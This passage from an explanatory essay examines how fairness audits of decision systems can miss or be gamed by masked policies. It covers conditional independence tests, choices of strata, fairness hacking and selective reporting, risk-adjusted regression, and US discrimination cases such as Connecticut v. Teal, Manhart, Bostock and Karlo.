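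The data have well-known defects. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, compiled them in 2016 from records of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 or 2014, so they describe defendants, not prisoners seeking parole. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a processing error that kept a disproportionate share of reoffenders in some files. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) notes that the records don't clearly show whether defendants were detained before trial, and cites advice against using COMPAS to demonstrate new fairness methods. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) summarises other objections by Bao and colleagues, including the lack of reliable ground truth about reoffending, errors in the recorded protected attribute, and racial bias in the other features.

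These defects undermine any conclusion about which defendants a parole board should release. They matter less for the delay in detection, because the tests compare release decisions, not reoffending records. But those records determine which strata have gaps and how many people each stratum contains, so the ratios of two and five are illustrations, not estimates for any real parole system.

### Is the problem impossible in principle?

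A theorem about conditional independence supports the claim that masking is nearly undetectable. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) considers tests that keep the false-alarm rate at or below a chosen level, such as 5%, for every continuous distribution in which conditional independence holds. It proves that such a test has at most a 5% chance of detecting any given violation, however much data it uses, which is no better than ignoring the data and flagging one system in 20 at random.

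This is difficult because a continuous variable can contain hidden information at any scale. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two quantities both depend on the thirtieth decimal place of a third. That digit is the only connection between them, but anyone who doesn't know it would see strong dependence even after conditioning on the third quantity. An auditor can't rule out every such pattern without also losing the ability to detect real dependence.

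The theorem doesn't apply when an auditor conditions on department or income band. Shah and Peters state that the conditioning variable must be continuous, and that if it takes only two values, an analyst can run a test for each value and combine the results. The theorem would matter for an auditor who conditioned on exact income, which hardly any two applicants share. In practice, auditors divide income into bands, and the choice of bands creates other problems.

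*Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* (Sutherland, 2026) strengthens the earlier results for both kinds of variable. With continuous variables, any given test will barely detect some violations, even if its false-alarm rate only has to settle at 5% eventually. With discrete variables, some tests limit false alarms at every sample size and make only finitely many mistakes as the data accumulate.

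The cost for discrete strata is therefore data, and computer scientists know how much. Canonne, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2017), in *Testing Conditional Independence of Discrete Distributions*, worked out the number of observations needed to tell conditional independence from a violation of size ε with a probability of at least two thirds. Here ε is the smallest share of the total probability that would have to move to make the decision independent of the group in every stratum. With two groups, two outcomes and k strata, the number is proportional to:

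max( √k / ε², min( k^(7/8) / ε, k^(6/7) / ε^(8/7) ) )

Up to a constant factor, one test needs only as many observations as the formula gives, and no test can work with fewer. Doubling the number of strata less than doubles the data required. In the example with 20-point gaps, ε is about 0.1. If the constants are ignored, the first term is then the largest for up to a few hundred strata, so in that range the data required grows only with the square root of the number of strata. The chi-squared approximation gives similar growth, from about 400 decisions for ten strata to about 1,000 for a hundred.

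A thousand decisions spread over a hundred strata average only ten per stratum, and the usual chi-squared threshold becomes unreliable with so few. Kim and colleagues proved that if the number of strata grows faster than the number of decisions, the test's power against the worst violations falls to zero. Every stratum raises the threshold, including the many empty ones. Fisher's combined test has the same weakness in the parole simulation, where the strata with no releases raise the threshold.

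A permutation test avoids this. The auditor shuffles the group labels within each stratum and recalculates the statistic, a few hundred times over. If the real statistic is among the largest 5%, the auditor rejects parity. Under parity, the real labels are equivalent to one more random shuffle, so the false-alarm rate is correct at any sample size. Kim and colleagues combine this procedure with a statistic based on that of Canonne and colleagues, which uses only strata with at least four people. They proved that the combined test needs no more data than the best possible test, up to a constant factor. Their software is free, so an auditor with a list of strata can already run a valid test.

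Testing is much less dependable when the conditioning features are continuous or numerous. A common approach uses regression to predict both the decision and the group from the features, then checks whether the prediction errors are related. But errors in those regressions can look like real dependence, as He and colleagues show. In two simulated settings where conditional independence held, a popular test meant to raise false alarms 5% of the time raised them 10% and 21% of the time. At those rates, an auditor would wrongly accuse up to about one in five fair systems. *Conditional independence testing through marginal permutation* (2026) reports that thresholds based on shuffling substantially improve the false-alarm rate of some regression-based tests when data are sparse. However, that method shuffles across the whole sample, not within strata, and it guarantees the correct rate only in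 large samples unless the variables are also independent without conditioning.

Some newer tests share CMH's flaw. Shah and Peters's generalised covariance measure averages the signed product of the two prediction errors. He et al. constructed data in which the dependence alternates between positive and negative as the conditioning variable changes, so the average is zero and the measure cannot detect the dependence. When applied to two groups in discrete strata, the measure weights each stratum's gap in the same way as CMH, so it can miss a masked policy for the same reason.

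### Changing the weights

An auditor who has to report a single average can still find many hidden gaps by recalculating it with different weights. In the two-department example, the gaps cancel only if the large department has exactly two thirds of the weight.

| Weights | Large department | Small department | Averaged gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants | 67% | 33% | 0 points |
| Equal | 50% | 50% | +25 |
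| Share of group 0's applicants | 20% | 80% | +70 |
| Share of group 1's applicants | 90% | 10% | −35 |
| CMH | 53% | 47% | +21 |

The average changes sign as well as size, which is itself a sign that the groups' relative treatment differs between departments.

Equal weights don't always help. In the physics and biology example, the departments are the same size, so equal weights match the original ones and the gap stays at zero. Weighting by group 0's applicants gives a gap of −3 points, and weighting by group 1's gives +7. An auditor would need many more decisions to distinguish these gaps from chance.

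A regulator could require a zero average under several published sets of weights. Each set adds one equation to the optimiser's linear program, so a firm with ten departments could still easily mask its gaps under five sets. With as many independent sets of weights as there are strata, the only solution is a zero gap in every stratum, which makes the requirement equivalent to the conditional test. A test whose weights stay secret until after the decisions would be harder to game, because a firm can't balance its gaps against weights it doesn't know.

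However, the auditor must not choose the weights by looking at the same decisions, because with enough weightings to try, even a fair system will appear to have a significant gap under one of them. If an auditor searches every possible set of weights for the largest z-score, the square of that score equals the sum of the squared z-scores for the separate strata. The auditor should therefore compare the squared score with a chi-squared threshold with one degree of freedom per stratum, as in the earlier test.

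The auditor can also split the data, using half of the decisions to guess which group is ahead in each stratum. The auditor then reverses the sign of the gap where group 0 is ahead and tests the average on the other half. Scheidegger and colleagues have a similar scheme for the covariance measure, which He and colleagues discuss. If that scheme predicts the signs well, it comes close to averaging the absolute sizes of the gaps. In the example with ten alternating strata, splitting the data would take roughly 650 decisions, more than the chi-squared sum needs but fewer than Holm needs.

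### Searching for unknown subgroups

These tests all require the auditor to know which strata to compare. When the inequality lies in some unknown combination of protected attributes, as in fairness gerrymandering, the auditor has to search for that combination.

This search needs less data than one might expect from the number of subgroups. Kearns and colleagues measure unfairness to a subgroup as its share of the population times the difference between its selection rate and the overall rate, so very small subgroups count for little. With d yes-or-no attributes, the amount of data needed to estimate the unfairness to all subgroups at once grows only in proportion to d.

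The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. If a subgroup is defined by whether each attribute must be "yes", must be "no" or can be either, ten attributes give 59,049 subgroups, which a computer can check one by one, but thirty give about 206 trillion.

Kearns and colleagues proved that this search is equivalent to a standard problem in machine learning. Suppose a system selects half of all applicants, but only 30% of a subgroup that makes up a quarter of them. Someone who predicts rejection for everyone in that subgroup and selection for everyone else will be right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An auditor who finds an unfairly treated subgroup can therefore use it to predict decisions from protected attributes. Conversely, a rule that predicts the decisions better than chance picks out a subgroup with an unusual selection rate.

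Agnostic learning means finding a nearly optimal rule of this kind without assuming that any rule in the class is perfect. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no algorithm can always do this in a reasonable time, even for simple classes such as combinations of yes-or-no attributes or weighted sums with a cut-off. Because auditing is equivalent to agnostic learning, no auditing algorithm can always find an unfairly treated subgroup in a reasonable time either.

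That result applies to the worst case. Logistic regression, boosting and neural networks routinely find good rules in real data, even though the general problem is just as hard for them. The equivalence holds for each dataset separately, so if one of these methods can predict a system's decisions from the protected attributes in a dataset, an auditor can use it to find an unfairly treated subgroup there. Kearns and colleagues did this with simple regression in experiments on crime data.

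If such a search finds a subgroup with a gap, the auditor can confirm the gap by running an ordinary two-group test on decisions the search didn't use. If it finds none, the system may be fair, or the search may have missed a subgroup that a better method would find.

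## Can the conditional test be gamed as well?

Whoever chooses the strata can game the conditional test. Parity within a stratum is raw parity among the people in that stratum. A firm can't offset a gap in one stratum with an opposite gap in another, but gaps can still cancel within a stratum, and a badly chosen stratum can make discrimination look like a difference in qualifications. Ghassemi and colleagues let the user choose the legitimate feature, so if the user is the firm under audit, it can influence its own result.

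### Strata that hide or invent discrimination

An auditor who leaves out a legitimate feature can find discrimination that didn't happen, an error statisticians call omitted-variable bias. Suppose loan officers consider payment history, which differs on average between racial groups, but the bank's records don't include it. Applicants who look alike in the records then get different decisions for a legitimate reason, and the test shows a racial gap.

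Adding features can cause the opposite error, which the legal scholar Ian Ayres calls included-variable bias. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) illustrates it with the Duke Power Company, which in 1955 began requiring a high school diploma for promotion. The rule excluded most black employees, and the US Supreme Court later found that it had little to do with job performance.

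In a hypothetical company, 60 of 100 white workers and 20 of 100 black workers have diplomas. The company promotes half of the workers with diplomas and nobody else, so it promotes 30 white and 10 black workers. If an auditor stratifies by diploma, the promotion rate is 50% for both races among workers with diplomas and zero for both among the others. The company passes the conditional test perfectly because the auditor has stratified by the same requirement that does the harm.

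Redlining, the practice of refusing mortgages in minority neighbourhoods, works the same way. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes a bank that estimates risk from an applicant's neighbourhood alone and ignores income and credit history. The bank can then turn away creditworthy minority applicants while treating everyone in a neighbourhood alike. Adding income to the neighbourhood strata wouldn't expose this, because neighbours would still get the same decision at every income. The auditor has to stop grouping applicants by neighbourhood and compare those with similar incomes and credit histories.

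Many features are partly legitimate. A postcode may help predict the value of a house as well as the race of its owner. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a university admissions test. Race affects applicants' schooling, which affects both how well prepared they are and how much coaching they get for the test. An admissions committee might accept differences due to preparation but not those due to coaching. The test score reflects both, so an auditor who stratifies by score accepts both kinds of difference.

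### Comparing people by risk

Jung and colleagues propose a way around this choice for decisions with a clear, measurable purpose. Their method, risk-adjusted regression, has three steps:

1. Use all the available information, including race, to estimate each person's risk, such as the chance that a pedestrian is carrying a weapon.
2. Compare how often the groups face the decision at the same estimated risk, without adjusting for anything else.
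3. Calculate how much an unrecorded factor could change the answer.

A feature then counts only to the extent that it predicts the outcome. A diploma that does not predict job performance would not affect the estimated risk, so it could not justify a gap between groups.

They applied the method to 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York City between 2008 and 2011. Officers frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the black people and 58% of the Hispanic people. The table gives the odds of a frisk (the share frisked divided by the share not frisked) relative to those for white people.

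| Adjustment | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 1.7 | about 1.7 |
| Every recorded feature | about 1.2 | about 1.2 |
| Estimated risk | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Estimated risk and location | 2.0 | 1.6 |

Adjusting for every recorded feature removes most of the disparity, even though Jung and colleagues left out hair and eye colour as obvious proxies for race. One reason is that officers recorded reasons such as "furtive movements", which were related to race but barely predicted whether someone had a weapon. Adjusting for risk instead makes the disparity larger than in the raw figures. An estimated 2.7% of the white people stopped were armed, compared with 1.5% of the black people and 1.7% of the Hispanic people.

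A simulation suggests that the smaller figures measure the direct effect of race rather than the whole unjustified disparity. Jung and colleagues generated stops in which race had no direct effect on the decision to frisk, but officers relied on features that were poor guides to risk. At equal risk, black people had 1.6 times the odds of being frisked and Hispanic people 1.7 times. The regression with every feature found almost no disparity, which was correct as a test of whether officers used race directly, but it missed the unjustified burden that their other criteria imposed. The risk-adjusted regression recovered the true disparities almost exactly.

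The third step matters because officers may react to things they don't write down, such as how a pedestrian responds to questions. Jung and colleagues considered a hidden factor that could triple both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon. To check that this allowance was large enough, they deleted 20 important variables from the simulated data, and the resulting range still easily contained the true value. With the same allowance in the real data, black and Hispanic people remained more likely to be frisked than white people of equal risk.

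This method moves the difficulty from choosing the features to choosing the outcome. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that police arrest black people more often than white people for the same minor drug offences. A risk score trained on arrests would therefore overstate the risk for black people, and an auditor who adjusted for that score would excuse some of the discrimination that produced the arrests. Whether police find a weapon is a more reliable outcome, but few decisions have one as clear.

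The headline figure is also an average over levels of risk, so it can hide opposite gaps just as averaged parity can. In the New York data, officers frisked low-risk Hispanic people more often than low-risk black people, but frisked high-risk Hispanic people less often than high-risk black people. Jung and colleagues note that the conclusion about these two groups depends heavily on how the analyst averages. If most Hispanic people in the data were low-risk and most black people high-risk, most members of each group would be frisked more often than equally risky members of the other. An auditor can avoid the problem by dividing risk into bands and reporting the gap in each.

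### Strata that are too coarse

Dividing a number such as income or risk into bands can make the test's result depend on where the bands begin and end. Suppose a lender has 100 male and 100 female applicants in each of four income ranges.

| Income | Men approved | Women approved | Gap (women minus men) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $20,000 | 10% | 30% | +20 points |
| $20,000–$40,000 | 30% | 10% | −20 |
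| $40,000–$60,000 | 60% | 80% | +20 |
| Over $60,000 | 80% | 60% | −20 |

If the auditor merges these ranges into two bands, divided at $40,000, the lender approves 20% of each sex in the lower band and 70% of each in the upper one, so the conditional test shows no gap. With three bands, divided at $20,000 and $60,000, the middle band still shows no gap, but the outer bands show 20-point gaps in opposite directions.

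The university with two departments could do the same by reporting them as a single faculty. Its masked policy admits 10% of each group overall, so the faculty would show no gap.

Merging strata can also create a gap where none existed. Like the raw gap, the gap in a merged stratum consists of an average of the gaps inside it and a composition term. If women have lower incomes than men within a wide band, a lender that treats equal incomes equally will approve women at a lower rate in that band. Coarse strata can therefore harm a fair firm as well as help a discriminatory one.

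An optimiser can exploit coarse strata without any information that they are coarse. If a developer merges ten strata into two and requires parity in each of the two, the constraints leave 17 free dimensions at a fixed selection rate, compared with 18 under averaged parity and nine under parity in all ten strata. A conditional constraint on coarse strata can therefore give the optimiser nearly as much freedom as the averaged constraint.

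### Strata that are too fine

If applicants are divided into very fine strata, there is nobody left to compare within each one. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and an employer hires 60 of the men and 40 of the women. If the employer treated men and women equally, a gap this large would arise by chance only about 0.5% of the time.

The employer then sorts the applicants by grade, age, experience and postcode into 100 strata of two people each. If the sorting is unrelated to sex, about half of the strata contain two men or two women and offer no comparison. If it is also unrelated to hiring, the other 50 strata divide on average as follows:

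| Result in the stratum | Number of strata |
|---|---|
| Only the man hired | 18 |
| Only the woman hired | 8 |
| Both or neither hired | 24 |

Fisher's exact test can't detect discrimination in a stratum with one man, one woman and one place. Under equal treatment, each is equally likely to get the place, so the p-value is always 1. An employer could hire the man over the woman in every such stratum and still pass. The chi-squared sum can't detect this either, because each of these strata adds exactly 2 to it, whoever gets the place.

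The auditor could still count the directions of the gaps, and a split of 18 to 8 suggests that the employer favours men. But a split at least that uneven would arise by chance about 8% of the time, so the evidence is much weaker than before the sorting. Counting directions also lets opposite gaps cancel. With strata this small, the auditor can only use a signed test, which a masked policy can pass.

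Somewhat larger strata may still be too small. With 100 strata, Holm's correction requires a p-value below 0.05% in at least one of them. If a stratum has equal numbers of men and women, it needs at least eight of each to reach that threshold, even if the employer hires all the men and none of the women. An audit of 100 such strata would need 1,600 applicants just to detect complete exclusion in every stratum where it occurs.

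Strata that contain only one group are a more serious loophole. The definition that Ghassemi and colleagues use requires equal treatment only where both groups are present. In a segregated city, a bank that stratified by street might have few streets with both black and white applicants. It could refuse every applicant on the other streets without failing the test. An auditor can guard against this by reporting what share of each group falls in strata that contain both groups.

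### Choosing what to report

A firm can also run many honest tests and publish only the favorable results. Meding and Hagendorff (2023), in *Fairness Hacking*, compare this to p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a significant result. They distinguish between choosing which attributes to test, such as race or age, and choosing which fairness metric to use.

They demonstrate both with a model that predicts how much medical care people use, trained on a US health survey with 134 yes-or-no attributes. The next table gives the gap for race on three metrics, with 95% confidence intervals for race alone and wider intervals that allow for testing all 134 attributes. Equal opportunity compares how often the model correctly identifies people who have the outcome.

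| Metric | Gap | Race alone | Corrected for 134 attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | −12.1 points | −23.8 to −0.3 | −33.4 to +9.3 |
| Error rate | −6.4 | −10.1 to −2.7 | −13.1 to +0.4 |
| Raw parity | −8.4 | −11.8 to −5.0 | −14.6 to −2.2 |

All three gaps are significant if race is the only attribute tested, but only the raw parity gap remains significant after the correction. Meding and Hagendorff recommend such corrections to prevent false alarms. However, a firm that wants to find nothing can add 133 attributes that nobody asked about and make a racial gap statistically insignificant, much as the employer above did by adding strata. The correction is a safeguard only if someone sets the list of attributes beforehand.

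The choice of metric can change which group appears worse off. Meding and Hagendorff calculated 12 metrics for race, of which four pointed to bias against white people and eight to bias against black people. In a separate simulation, a model was 70 percentage points more accurate for one group than for the other, but three metrics, including raw parity, showed no significant bias.

The 2016 dispute over COMPAS risk scores is perhaps the best-known case, though this is not to accuse either side of deliberate manipulation. ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were more likely to have received a medium or high score. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate. Both comparisons were conditional, but ProPublica held the outcome fixed while Northpointe held the score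 fixed.

A firm could also choose a favourable sample. In *D-Hacking*, Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) randomly split mortgage data from Boston into training and test sets ten times. On each split, they trained four types of model using software designed to reduce the gap in selection rates between men and women. Logistic regression had the largest average gap, at 20.1 percentage points, compared with 9.0 to 10.6 for the others. But on its best split, its gap was 6.7 points, smaller than that of any other model on the same split. A firm that reported only that split could make the model with the largest average gap look like the fairest.

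The gap can also change when a model is applied to new people. Black and colleagues trained a logistic regression on mortgage data from one part of Boston. Its gap was 8.7 points there and 30.6 points in another part of the city.

These experiments measured raw parity. Gaps within strata would vary more between divisions because each stratum has fewer people, but a firm would need a division in which every stratum looked good. The conditional test could therefore be easier or harder to game this way. Either way, an average over many divisions is harder to manipulate than one chosen result. Black and colleagues also want developers to register their planned fairness tests, document every analysis they run and give users a tool for checking the model on their own data. Meding and Hagendorff propose similar measures and add that developers should justify their choice of metric before seeing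 the results.

### Who gets chosen within a stratum

Even if the strata are well chosen and the reporting is complete, parity within strata, like raw parity, doesn't determine which members of each group an employer selects. The employer could still choose carefully from one group and at random from the other. Finer strata would limit this, but each would soon contain too few people for a useful comparison.

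The outcome test, proposed by the economist Gary Becker, can help. An auditor compares how often the people selected from each group succeed. If an employer chooses carelessly from one group, its recruits from that group will tend to do worse. If a lender holds one group to a higher standard, its borrowers from that group will tend to repay more often.

The outcome test can also mislead. Jung and colleagues imagine a bank that lends to everyone with at least a 90% chance of repaying. White applicants have either a 95% or a 50% chance, and black applicants either a 99% or a 50% chance. The bank's black borrowers repay more often, as if the bank held black applicants to a higher standard, although it applies the same standard to everyone. The test compares average repayment rates, whereas a double standard would affect applicants close to the cut-off.

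### Can equal treatment within strata make people worse off?

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023), a longer version of the 2018 article of the same title, argues that enforcing formal fairness criteria can harm the groups they are meant to protect. Its main example is diabetes screening. A test is worthwhile if the patient's risk exceeds the cost of testing divided by the benefit of early treatment. If the benefit is 50 times the cost, for example, doctors should test anyone with a risk above 2%.

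Corbett-Davies and colleagues use survey data on about 15,000 US adults and a cut-off of 1.5% diabetes risk for testing. Asian Americans have a higher risk of diabetes than white Americans of the same age and body mass index. A doctor who considers only age and body mass index treats the two groups identically within each stratum, but the 1.5% cut-off works like a cut-off of about 1% for white patients and 3% for Asian patients. As a result, some white patients are tested unnecessarily, while some Asian patients miss tests they need. Both groups are worse off, and nobody gains in return because the number of tests is not limited.

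Raw parity causes the same two kinds of harm here. With accurate risk estimates and a 1.5% cut-off, doctors would screen 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans. To screen 75% of each group, they would have to raise the cut-off to 2.2% for Asian Americans and lower it to 1% for white Americans.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues also prove that the benefit-maximising policy violates raw parity for almost every set of risk distributions. The same reasoning applies within a stratum if the groups' risks still differ there, so the benefit-maximising policy will usually violate parity there too.

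Meeting the conditional criterion may do less harm than meeting raw parity, however. In a 2017 study of pretrial detention in Broward County, Corbett-Davies and colleagues compared each criterion with a policy designed only to prevent violent crime. Raw parity increased violent crime by released defendants by an estimated 9%, and 17% of the people detained were low-risk. For the conditional criterion, the figures were 4% and 10%. They caution that the result depends heavily on which factors count as legitimate.

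One reply to the welfare objection is that it applies to poorly chosen strata. If doctors stratify by accurate risk estimates instead of age and body mass index, a single cut-off treats both groups alike in every stratum and gives each patient the right advice. But estimating risk accurately requires using race, which some laws forbid and some patients may distrust. Corbett-Davies and colleagues accept that the social benefits of ignoring race can outweigh the loss of accuracy, which is sometimes smaller than expected.

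Another reply is that equal treatment matters for its own sake. This reply is weak in the diabetes example, where patients of both races would prefer the more accurate rule. It is stronger when people compete for a fixed number of places, because giving a place to one person denies it to someone else.

### When the strata are themselves unjust

The most basic objection is that parity within strata permits any inequality that results from groups being distributed differently across the strata. If past discrimination has left one group with lower incomes, a lender that treats applicants with equal incomes equally will pass on the effects. Patty and Penn note that some economic models take differences in qualifications as given, with historical discrimination as one possible cause. In other models, the groups start out identical and employers' beliefs create the difference. If employers expect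 few members of a group to be qualified, its members have less reason to invest in qualifications, and the belief becomes true. An auditor who stratified by qualification would then treat a result of discrimination as a justification for it.

This is the best case for raw parity. Parity makes the institution bear some of the burden of an injustice that would otherwise fall entirely on the disadvantaged group, and it may encourage people to gain qualifications that employers previously ignored. A defender of the conditional test can answer that a lender didn't cause the income gap and can't close it by making loans that people can't repay.

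The case for raw parity depends largely on whether the favourable decision helps people who have less of the legitimate feature. A place at a good school may help a child whose earlier schooling was poor, so a gap in earlier test scores is a weak reason for a gap in admissions. A loan that ends in default can leave the borrower worse off. Raw parity is therefore more convincing for schools than for lenders, even if the same injustice caused both gaps. Corbett-Davies and Goel agree that different standards for different groups can sometimes be justified, for example to improve the long-run distribution of wealth, but they doubt that a fixed parity rule is a good way to set those standards.

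A regulator could take a position between these and accept only some of the routes by which the protected attribute affects a decision. Under the approach in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023), a court decides which routes count as business necessity, and that decision determines how close the predictions must come to raw parity.

Removing a single route can be surprisingly restrictive. Suppose the admissions committee sees only race and test scores, and wants to remove the effect of coaching. The strictest version requires each applicant's chance of admission to equal the average chance of their counterparts of another race, whose scores reflect the coaching typical of that race. For the applicant with the highest chance, the average can be that high only if every counterpart has the same chance. If a counterpart could have any score, everyone of the other race must have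 that chance, and the same argument in reverse extends it to everyone else. The committee would then have to admit people by lottery. To avoid that, it would need a measure of academic preparation that coaching doesn't affect.

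## Does discrimination law look at totals or at comparable people?

Discrimination law looks at both, for different purposes. In the United States, unequal totals can be enough to start a case, but equal totals don't excuse an employer that has treated individuals unequally. A masked policy can therefore be unlawful even if it passes every aggregate test. Some tools that regulators use are more lenient than the case law and would fail to flag such a policy.

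### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A worker can sue under it for disparate treatment if the employer intentionally treated them worse because of one of these protected attributes. A worker can also sue for disparate impact, even if the employer didn't intend to discriminate, when a requirement that applies to everyone excludes more of one group without sufficient reason.

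Few employers admit to discriminating, so courts usually infer disparate treatment from the circumstances. The Congressional Research Service's *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2026), a briefing for Congress, sets out the usual steps, which come from the 1973 case *McDonnell Douglas*. Plaintiffs first show that they have a protected trait, that they were qualified, that the employer acted against them, and that someone without the trait fared better. The test therefore compares comparable people, though often only two or three. The employer must then give a nondiscriminatory reason, and the plaintiff can try to show that the reason is a pretext.

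A disparate impact case normally starts with an aggregate comparison, in which the plaintiff shows that a requirement excludes a much larger share of one group than of another. The employer must then show that the requirement is related to the job. This second step determines which factors can justify a difference between groups, as the choice of strata does in a conditional test. An auditor who stratifies by diploma assumes that a diploma is a legitimate reason for a difference, whereas a court makes the employer prove it.

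### Why a balanced total is no defence

The leading case on totals is the US Supreme Court's *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). In December 1978, Connecticut gave a written test to employees who wanted permanent jobs as welfare supervisors. Four black employees who had done the job provisionally for almost two years failed the test and were no longer considered for the permanent jobs. They sued, arguing that the test excluded a disproportionate number of black candidates and had nothing to do with the job. About a month before the trial, the state promoted 46 people from the list of those who had passed.

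| Stage | Black candidates | White candidates | Black rate as a share of white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the test | 26 of 48 (54.2%) | 206 of 259 (79.5%) | 68% |
| Promoted, among those who passed | 11 of 26 (42.3%) | 35 of 206 (17.0%) | 249% |
| Promoted, among all candidates | 11 of 48 (22.9%) | 35 of 259 (13.5%) | 170% |

Black candidates were 25 points behind white candidates at the first stage and 25 points ahead at the second. Overall, they were more likely to be promoted, and Connecticut argued that this "bottom line" was a complete defence.

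The Court rejected that argument by five votes to four. Title VII forbids an employer to classify workers in a way that would deprive "any individual" of opportunities because of race. The 22 black candidates who failed gained nothing from the promotion of 11 others. Justice William Brennan wrote for the majority that Congress had never intended to let employers discriminate against some members of a group merely because they favoured other members.

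Justice Lewis Powell's dissent makes the serious point that both sides should be able to use the same kind of evidence. The plaintiffs had not shown intentional discrimination and relied on group figures for the test, so in Powell's view the state should have been free to reply with group figures for the whole process. The majority relied on the wording of the statute, which protects individuals from barriers, and on the state's failure to show that the test measured anything a supervisor needed. That answer is convincing for the people who failed the test, but it is odd that they still need a gap between groups to bring the claim at all.

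*Teal* is sometimes a poor fit with the conditional test too. Suppose an auditor had stratified Connecticut's candidates by test result. The state promoted nobody who failed, and among those who passed, it promoted black candidates at a higher rate than white candidates. The auditor would have found no disadvantage to black candidates in either stratum. The Court found a possible violation because it compared pass rates and asked the state to justify the test, which the auditor would have taken for granted.

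The ruling is also easiest to apply to a pass-fail barrier. A hiring model may combine hundreds of features into one score, so that no single feature excludes anyone. Powell suggested that an employer that combined its measures this way might still be able to rely on the bottom line. A 1991 amendment to Title VII lets a court treat a whole decision process as one practice if its elements can't be separated. Because the combined figures would look fair, a plaintiff claiming disparate impact from a masked policy of this kind would have to persuade the court to examine one department's decisions separately.

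### Fairness to individuals

Disparate treatment is a more promising claim against a masked policy that uses the protected attribute directly. The Supreme Court considered a simple example of such a policy in *Phillips v. Martin Marietta* (1971). The company refused to hire women with preschool children but hired men who had them, although women made up 75 to 80% of the people in the job. The Court held that the rule violated Title VII unless the company could show that the job required it. An audit of the totals would have shown women ahead and missed the exclusion of women with preschool children.

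In *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the US Supreme Court extended the principle to cases where the statistics about a group are accurate. Because women live longer on average and so collect more pension payments, the department made female employees contribute 14.84% more than comparable men. It argued that equal contributions would be unfair to men as a class, because men would be subsidising women's pensions.

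The Court accepted that the generalisation about women was true but ruled that the department couldn't apply it to individuals. Many women die earlier than the average man, and they would have paid more throughout their careers without getting anything in return. The Court also noted that every group pension involves subsidies, such as the one unmarried workers provide to married ones. A neutral plan would cost men more in total, but the Court said this would not make it discriminatory, since any neutral practice affects some groups more than others. The Court thus chose equal treatment over equal totals, a distinction close to the one between an averaged gap and a composition term.

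*Manhart* rules out the most natural defense of a masked policy, that the model correctly predicted which group would do better in each department. Under this ruling, an accurate prediction about a group doesn't justify a decision about an individual.

Forty-two years later, in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the US Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to employers that dismissed workers for being gay or transgender. Justice Neil Gorsuch imagined an employer that fires Hannah for being insufficiently feminine and Bob for being insufficiently masculine. The employer may treat men and women about equally as groups, but it has fired two people partly because of their sex. Gorsuch wrote that this employer doubles its exposure under Title VII instead of avoiding it. The test is whether changing the employee's sex would have changed the decision.

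Suppose that the two departments in the university example belong to an employer, the 30 places are jobs, and groups 0 and 1 are men and women. The masked policy rejects all 180 women who apply to the large department, though each would have had an even chance of a job if she were a man. It also rejects all 80 men who apply to the small department, though each would have got a job if he were a woman. Up to 260 of the 300 applicants could therefore claim that their sex counted against them, even though the averaged test gives zero because the two disadvantages cancel out.

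Until recently, some of those claimants would have faced a higher standard of proof. The Sixth Circuit and four other federal appeals courts required members of a majority group to show "background circumstances" suggesting that their employer was the unusual employer that discriminates against the majority. In *Ames*, a heterosexual woman said that her employer had passed her over and demoted her because of her sexual orientation. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the extra requirement in June 2025 because Title VII gives every individual the same protection.

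That decision matters for masked policies because one way to meet the old requirement, according to the Congressional Research Service, was to produce statistics showing a pattern of discrimination against the majority. A masked policy would show no such pattern in its totals, so the claim could have failed before the employer had to explain anything.

Intent remains the difficult part. An employer that knowingly installs a model with sex as an input will struggle to deny that it meant to use sex. Intent is less clear if an optimiser reaches the same result through postcodes. In *Bostock*, the Court discussed an application form with a single box to tick for anyone who is black or Catholic. An employer that rejected everyone who ticked it would violate the law even if it never learned any applicant's race, because it had intentionally set a rule that depended on race or religion. A developer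 that uses data on sex to set the weight given to each postcode looks similar. But the developer could reply that it asked only for high rewards and a zero average, and never chose a rule about sex. *Bostock* doesn't settle this, because it concerned rules that people had chosen.

### Subgroups and age

An age discrimination case shows the statistical argument about totals most clearly. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act protects workers who are at least 40. In March 2009, a manufacturer of car glass dismissed about 100 salaried employees, and several who were over 50 sued for disparate impact. The company replied that workers over 40 had fared well as a group.

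An invented example shows how both sides could be right:

| Age | Employees | Dismissed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 200 | 25 | 12.5% |
| 40–49 | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| 50 and over | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| All 40 and over | 200 | 25 | 12.5% |

The standard comparison, between workers over and under 40, shows no gap. But 20% of workers over 50 lose their jobs, compared with 10% of all younger workers.

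In *Karlo v. Pittsburgh Glass Works, LLC* (2017), the Third Circuit allowed the claim. It wrote that adding the favoured workers in their forties "washes out the statistical evidence of a disparity". The court relied on *Teal* and treated the company's argument as another bottom-line defence. It also noted that the opposite rule would harm the oldest workers most, because an effect on people in their seventies is the easiest to hide in an average.

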